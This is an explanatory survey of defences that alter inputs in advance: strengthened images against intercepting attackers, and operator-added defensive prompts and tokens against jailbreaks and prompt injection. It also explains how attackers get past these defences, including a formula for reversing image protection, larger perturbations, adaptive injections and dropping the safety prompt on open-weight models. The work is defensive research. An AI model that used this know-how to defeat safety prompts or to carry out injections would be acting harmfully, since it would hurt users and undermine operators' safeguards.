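An adversary is harder to resist than fog because it looks for the most damaging change. *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks* (Moon, An and Song, 2021) considers an attacker who intercepts a photograph on its way to a website and perturbs it so that the site's classifier mislabels it. To prevent this, the user slightly alters the photograph before uploading it and discards the original.

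Suppose a photograph of a cat is 5 levels away from the point where the classifier would call it a dog. An interceptor who can move it by 8 levels can change the label. If the user first moves it 8 levels in the other direction, it is 13 levels away and the interceptor can't get that far. A real picture can cross into a wrong label in a great many directions, so the user has to solve an optimization problem with two levels:

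minimize [ max L( f(*x* + δ + η), *c* ) over η ] over δ, with no entry of δ or η larger than ε

Here δ is the user's change, η is the interceptor's and *c* is the label that the classifier gives the original. The inner search finds the most damaging tampering, and the outer search finds the change that makes this worst case as harmless as possible. It works as follows:

1. Start from the original picture, or from a random point close to it.
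2. Run PGD from several random starting points to find tampered versions with a high loss.
3. Average the gradients from these versions, and move the picture in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Clip the change to the budget, and go back to step 2.

The method uses the classifier's own prediction as the label, so the user doesn't have to supply one. If that prediction is wrong, the method makes the mistake harder to change.

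On CIFAR-10, with the protective and attacking perturbations each limited to 8/255, an adversarially trained classifier labelled 86.7% of untouched pictures correctly. Under a strong attack, its accuracy fell to 51.7% on ordinary pictures but only to 81.7% on strengthened ones. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, the classifier labelled 56.2% of untouched pictures correctly, and its accuracy under attack was 27.5% on ordinary pictures and 47.1% on strengthened ones.

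Moon and colleagues also tested an interceptor who knows the method, tries to reconstruct the original and attacks the reconstruction. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was then 86.7%, higher than against an interceptor who didn't know the method. That can't be a fair measure, because an informed interceptor could always ignore the extra knowledge. The figure is so high because Moon and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if the result differed too much from the original, even if the classifier got it wrong. A real interceptor wouldn't care about the distance from an original that nobody else has, so 81.7% is the better estimate. When the budget limited the total change to the picture instead of the change to each value, knowing the method helped the interceptor, lowering accuracy from 83.6% to 79.5%, still above the 71.2% for ordinary pictures.

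### Reversing the change

Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense*, found a simpler way to undo such protection. If *x′* is the protected picture and P is the protection method, the reversed picture is

2 · *x′* − P(*x′*)

This works because applying the protection again adds roughly the same change. If protection raised a value from 100 to 106, a second round would raise it to about 112, and 2 · 106 − 112 gives back the original 100.

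Wang and colleagues tested reversal on CIFAR-10 with a shortened version of Moon and colleagues' method. Protection raised accuracy under attack from 74.0% to 80.5%, and reversal lowered it to 73.6%. With Wang and colleagues' own method, which takes 0.02 seconds per picture, reversal lowered this accuracy from 86.3% to 76.2%.

Reversal worked only with the exact network the protector had used. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that users keep a private network as a secret key. Their tests used public networks, though, and an attacker could try the likely ones in turn. The researchers argue that this would be difficult in practice because the attacker would also need the right settings.

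Wang and colleagues reported that JPEG compression and DiffPure distorted the pictures but didn't cancel the protection. They counted removal as successful only if the processed picture both looked more like the original and was easier to attack, which is more than an interceptor needs. Still, this kind of protection may survive purification better than a cloak does. A cloak has to work against the content of the picture, for example by giving one person's face the features of another, whereas a helpful perturbation can reinforce the content. Wang and colleagues found that their perturbations for a picture of a car were car-shaped. A purifier should be less likely to remove a pattern that fits the picture.

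The interceptor can also override the protection without removing it, by making a larger change to the picture. With protection at 8/255, accuracy was 88.1% under an attack of the same size but 60.3% under one of 16/255. The protection still helped against the larger attack, since accuracy on unprotected pictures was 38.0%.

Making a classifier more confident isn't enough to resist such attacks. Wang and colleagues adapted the unadversarial method to whole pictures and tested it on ten classifiers. It raised average accuracy under attack only from 61.0% to 62.3%, while Moon and colleagues' method reached 73.1% and Wang and colleagues' own method reached 78.3%.

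Ordinary sharpening may also help. Liang and Pun (2026), in *Fast Preemptive Robustification*, averaged the perturbations that attack ten different classifiers and found that they tend to weaken a picture's fine detail. Sharpening the picture beforehand strengthens that detail and needs no surrogate model or search. When attackers didn't know about the sharpening, it lowered the success rate of attacks computed on other models by 12.7% on average, and the benefit survived JPEG compression at quality 40.

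Websites normally encrypt uploads, which prevents most interception in transit, so strengthening a picture would matter mainly when it passes through a service the user doesn't trust.

### Prompts that the operator adds

To make a model behave more safely, a chatbot's operator can add text or an image pattern, called a defensive prompt, to each message before the model receives it. Operators usually write these prompts by hand, but researchers have also computed them.

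An early example is robust prompt optimization, or RPO, from Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model break its safety rules. RPO searches for a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the operator places after the user's message. Like Moon and colleagues' method, it has two levels:

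minimize −log p( refusal | *a*(*x*), *s* ) over *s*

Here *x* is a harmful request, *s* is the defensive string and *a* is the known jailbreak that currently works best against that string. The loss is 0.69 if the model has a 50% chance of refusing and 0.01 if it has a 99% chance. The search replaces tokens in the string to lower the loss, and periodically checks whether another jailbreak now works better.

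Zhou and colleagues computed the string on Llama 2, a small open model, using 25 harmful requests. On GPT-4, it reduced the success rate of one automated jailbreak from 50% to 6%, but they had optimized the string against that jailbreak. In a broader test with six kinds of jailbreak, including four they hadn't optimized it against, the average success rate on GPT-4 fell only from 19.2% to 15.7%. The string slightly lowered the quality of ordinary answers, from 9.32 to 9.20 out of 10 on one test of GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that RPO doesn't usually make a model fully resistant.

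Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, dealt with a different danger. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI system reads for its user. Their defence adds five artificial tokens before the input. These aren't words but lists of numbers in the form that the model uses internally for words. With *t* for the five tokens, *x* for the input and *y* for the right response, the training minimizes

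−log p( *y* | *t*, *x* ) over *t*

Half of the inputs used to train the tokens contain an injected instruction, and for these the right response is the one the model would have given without it. Training takes about an hour on four powerful graphics cards and doesn't change the model. An application developer can use the tokens when reading untrusted documents and leave them out when answer quality matters more.

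Across four open models, hand-written injections succeeded 0.24% of the time in the largest test. This is about as good as retraining the model, while other prompt-based defences let more than 11% succeed. The protective tokens reduced the success rate of injections computed specifically to defeat the system from 95.2% to 48.8%. In this threat model, the attacker knows the tokens but can't change them, so every successful attack overrides the tokens rather than removing them. Prompt-based defences tested only on fixed attacks have often failed against attackers who adapt.

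### Changing the user's own input

An operator can also edit the user's message before the model reads it. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) describes rules that change individual characters. An evolutionary search finds the rules without access to the model's inner workings, and a single rule worked on every model tested without retraining.

The method in *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) is closer to a pixel perturbation. It slightly shifts the numbers that represent each word of the prompt in whatever direction makes the output safer. The shifts are so small that the nearest word is still the original one in every case. The operator computes them for each prompt after the user sends it, whereas someone who publishes a photograph has to choose its perturbation in advance.

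Models that accept both pictures and text also need protection against harmful pictures. Earlier methods added a safety perturbation to the uploaded picture, which also alters the visual information the model receives. *DAVSP* (2025) instead shrinks the picture and puts a trained border around it. The border can use any colours because it doesn't have to look good. With a border 30 pixels wide, a 336-pixel picture shrinks to 276 pixels and needs no further change.

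*The Safety Reminder* (2025) trains artificial tokens to reactivate a vision-language model's ability to recognize danger. Its experiments included adversarial images with perturbation budgets of up to 128/255, over ten times the 12/255 common for cloaks. An attacker trying to override a safety prompt doesn't need the image to look natural, so testing only small budgets would underestimate the threat.

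### What happens when the instruction is missing

*The Safety Operator* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a one-sentence safety instruction on Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight model from Google. The instruction told the model to be helpful and honest and to refuse dangerous requests. Attacks succeeded 13.8% of the time with the instruction and 26.5% without it. The model also wrongly refused more harmless requests with the instruction (19.6%) than without it (11.6%).

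To improve this trade-off, Dherin and colleagues looked at the list of numbers that enters a layer of the model just before it starts to answer. They compared the list with the instruction (A_safe) to the list without it (A_clean), using

λ = ⟨A_safe, A_clean⟩ / ‖A_clean‖²

If A_clean is (4, 0) and A_safe is (5, 1), λ is 20/16, or 1.25. A value close to 1 means that the instruction has little effect, provided that the two lists point in nearly the same direction, as they did in practice. The search changes the instruction to minimize

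average of −λ² over harmful requests + ρ · average of (1 − λ²)² over harmless ones

The first term strengthens the instruction's effect on harmful requests, and the second limits its effect on harmless ones. A larger ρ gives fewer needless refusals but weaker safety. Some intermediate values reduced needless refusals and improved safety, including on requests the search hadn't used. Dherin and colleagues didn't compare their instructions with other defences.

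### Who acts last

The table compares the methods with an ordinary cloak.

| Protection | Who adds it | Who can act afterwards | Can the adversary strip it? | Can the adversary override it? | Can the protector update it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloak on a published photograph | The owner | Anyone with a copy | Usually | Rarely needs to | Only on new copies |
| Pattern on an object | The object's designer | Anyone who can reach the object | Yes, by taking it off or covering it | Probably, but untested | Yes, by replacing it |
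| Strengthened picture | The picture's owner | Anyone who handles the file | Largely, with the protector's exact network | Often, with a larger change | Only on new copies |
| Defensive prompt on a hosted model | The operator | Users, by sending new messages | No | Sometimes | Yes, at any time |
| Defensive prompt on an open-weight model | Whoever runs the model | The same person | Yes, by leaving it out | No need to | Only if that person agrees |

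The operator of a hosted model has the strongest position, because outside users can't delete the defensive prompt and the operator can replace it every day. The contest between attackers and defenders that puts published cloaks at a disadvantage is less of a problem here, because an old prompt stops circulating once the operator withdraws it.

The operator's advantage is only partial, however. The operator handles every message last, but the defensive prompt usually stays the same from one message to the next, so users can see how the model responds and try something else until the prompt is updated. *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (2026) points out that RPO and two similar methods produce prompts that never change once the search has finished. Replacing the prompt helps only if the new one resists whatever defeated the old one.

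Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer controls the whole input and can leave out the protective prompt. In Dherin and colleagues' test, removing it nearly doubled the success rate of attacks. The remaining refusals came from the model's training, which a prompt can't replace.

### What protective inputs can do on their own

Protective inputs seem to work mainly by strengthening resistance that a model already has. When Wang and colleagues tried their method on two classifiers without adversarial training, accuracy under attack rose from 0.0% to 0.4% on one and from 2.5% to 4.0% on the other. It was hardly better when they computed the protection on the same classifier that was attacked. Zhou and colleagues found a similar limit with Vicuna, an older chatbot with little safety training. A set of hand-written jailbreaks succeeded 70% of the time with RPO and 79% without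 it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that RPO strengthens a model's existing tendency to refuse rather than creating a new one.

The same inputs can be valuable as an additional layer of defense. On an adversarially trained classifier, Wang and colleagues' method raised accuracy under attack from 77.1% to 88.1%. On a classifier without such training, a purifier alone gave 87.5%, and adding their method raised this to 93.3%. These figures may overstate the purifier's contribution, since Wang and colleagues note that adaptive attacks can still defeat purifiers. The developer of a hosted model can also use a prompt to respond quickly to a newly discovered failure while preparing a better-trained model or checking requests with a separate filter, as image editors already do.

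A prompt can't be the only safeguard when one failure would do serious harm. A defence that fails against 48.8% of the strongest injections is far too unreliable for an AI agent that can read web pages and send its user's email. Chen and colleagues describe system-level defences that restrict what an application can do, which can block some harmful actions even after an injection has misled the model. They make the application less useful, but they don't depend on the model following its prompt.
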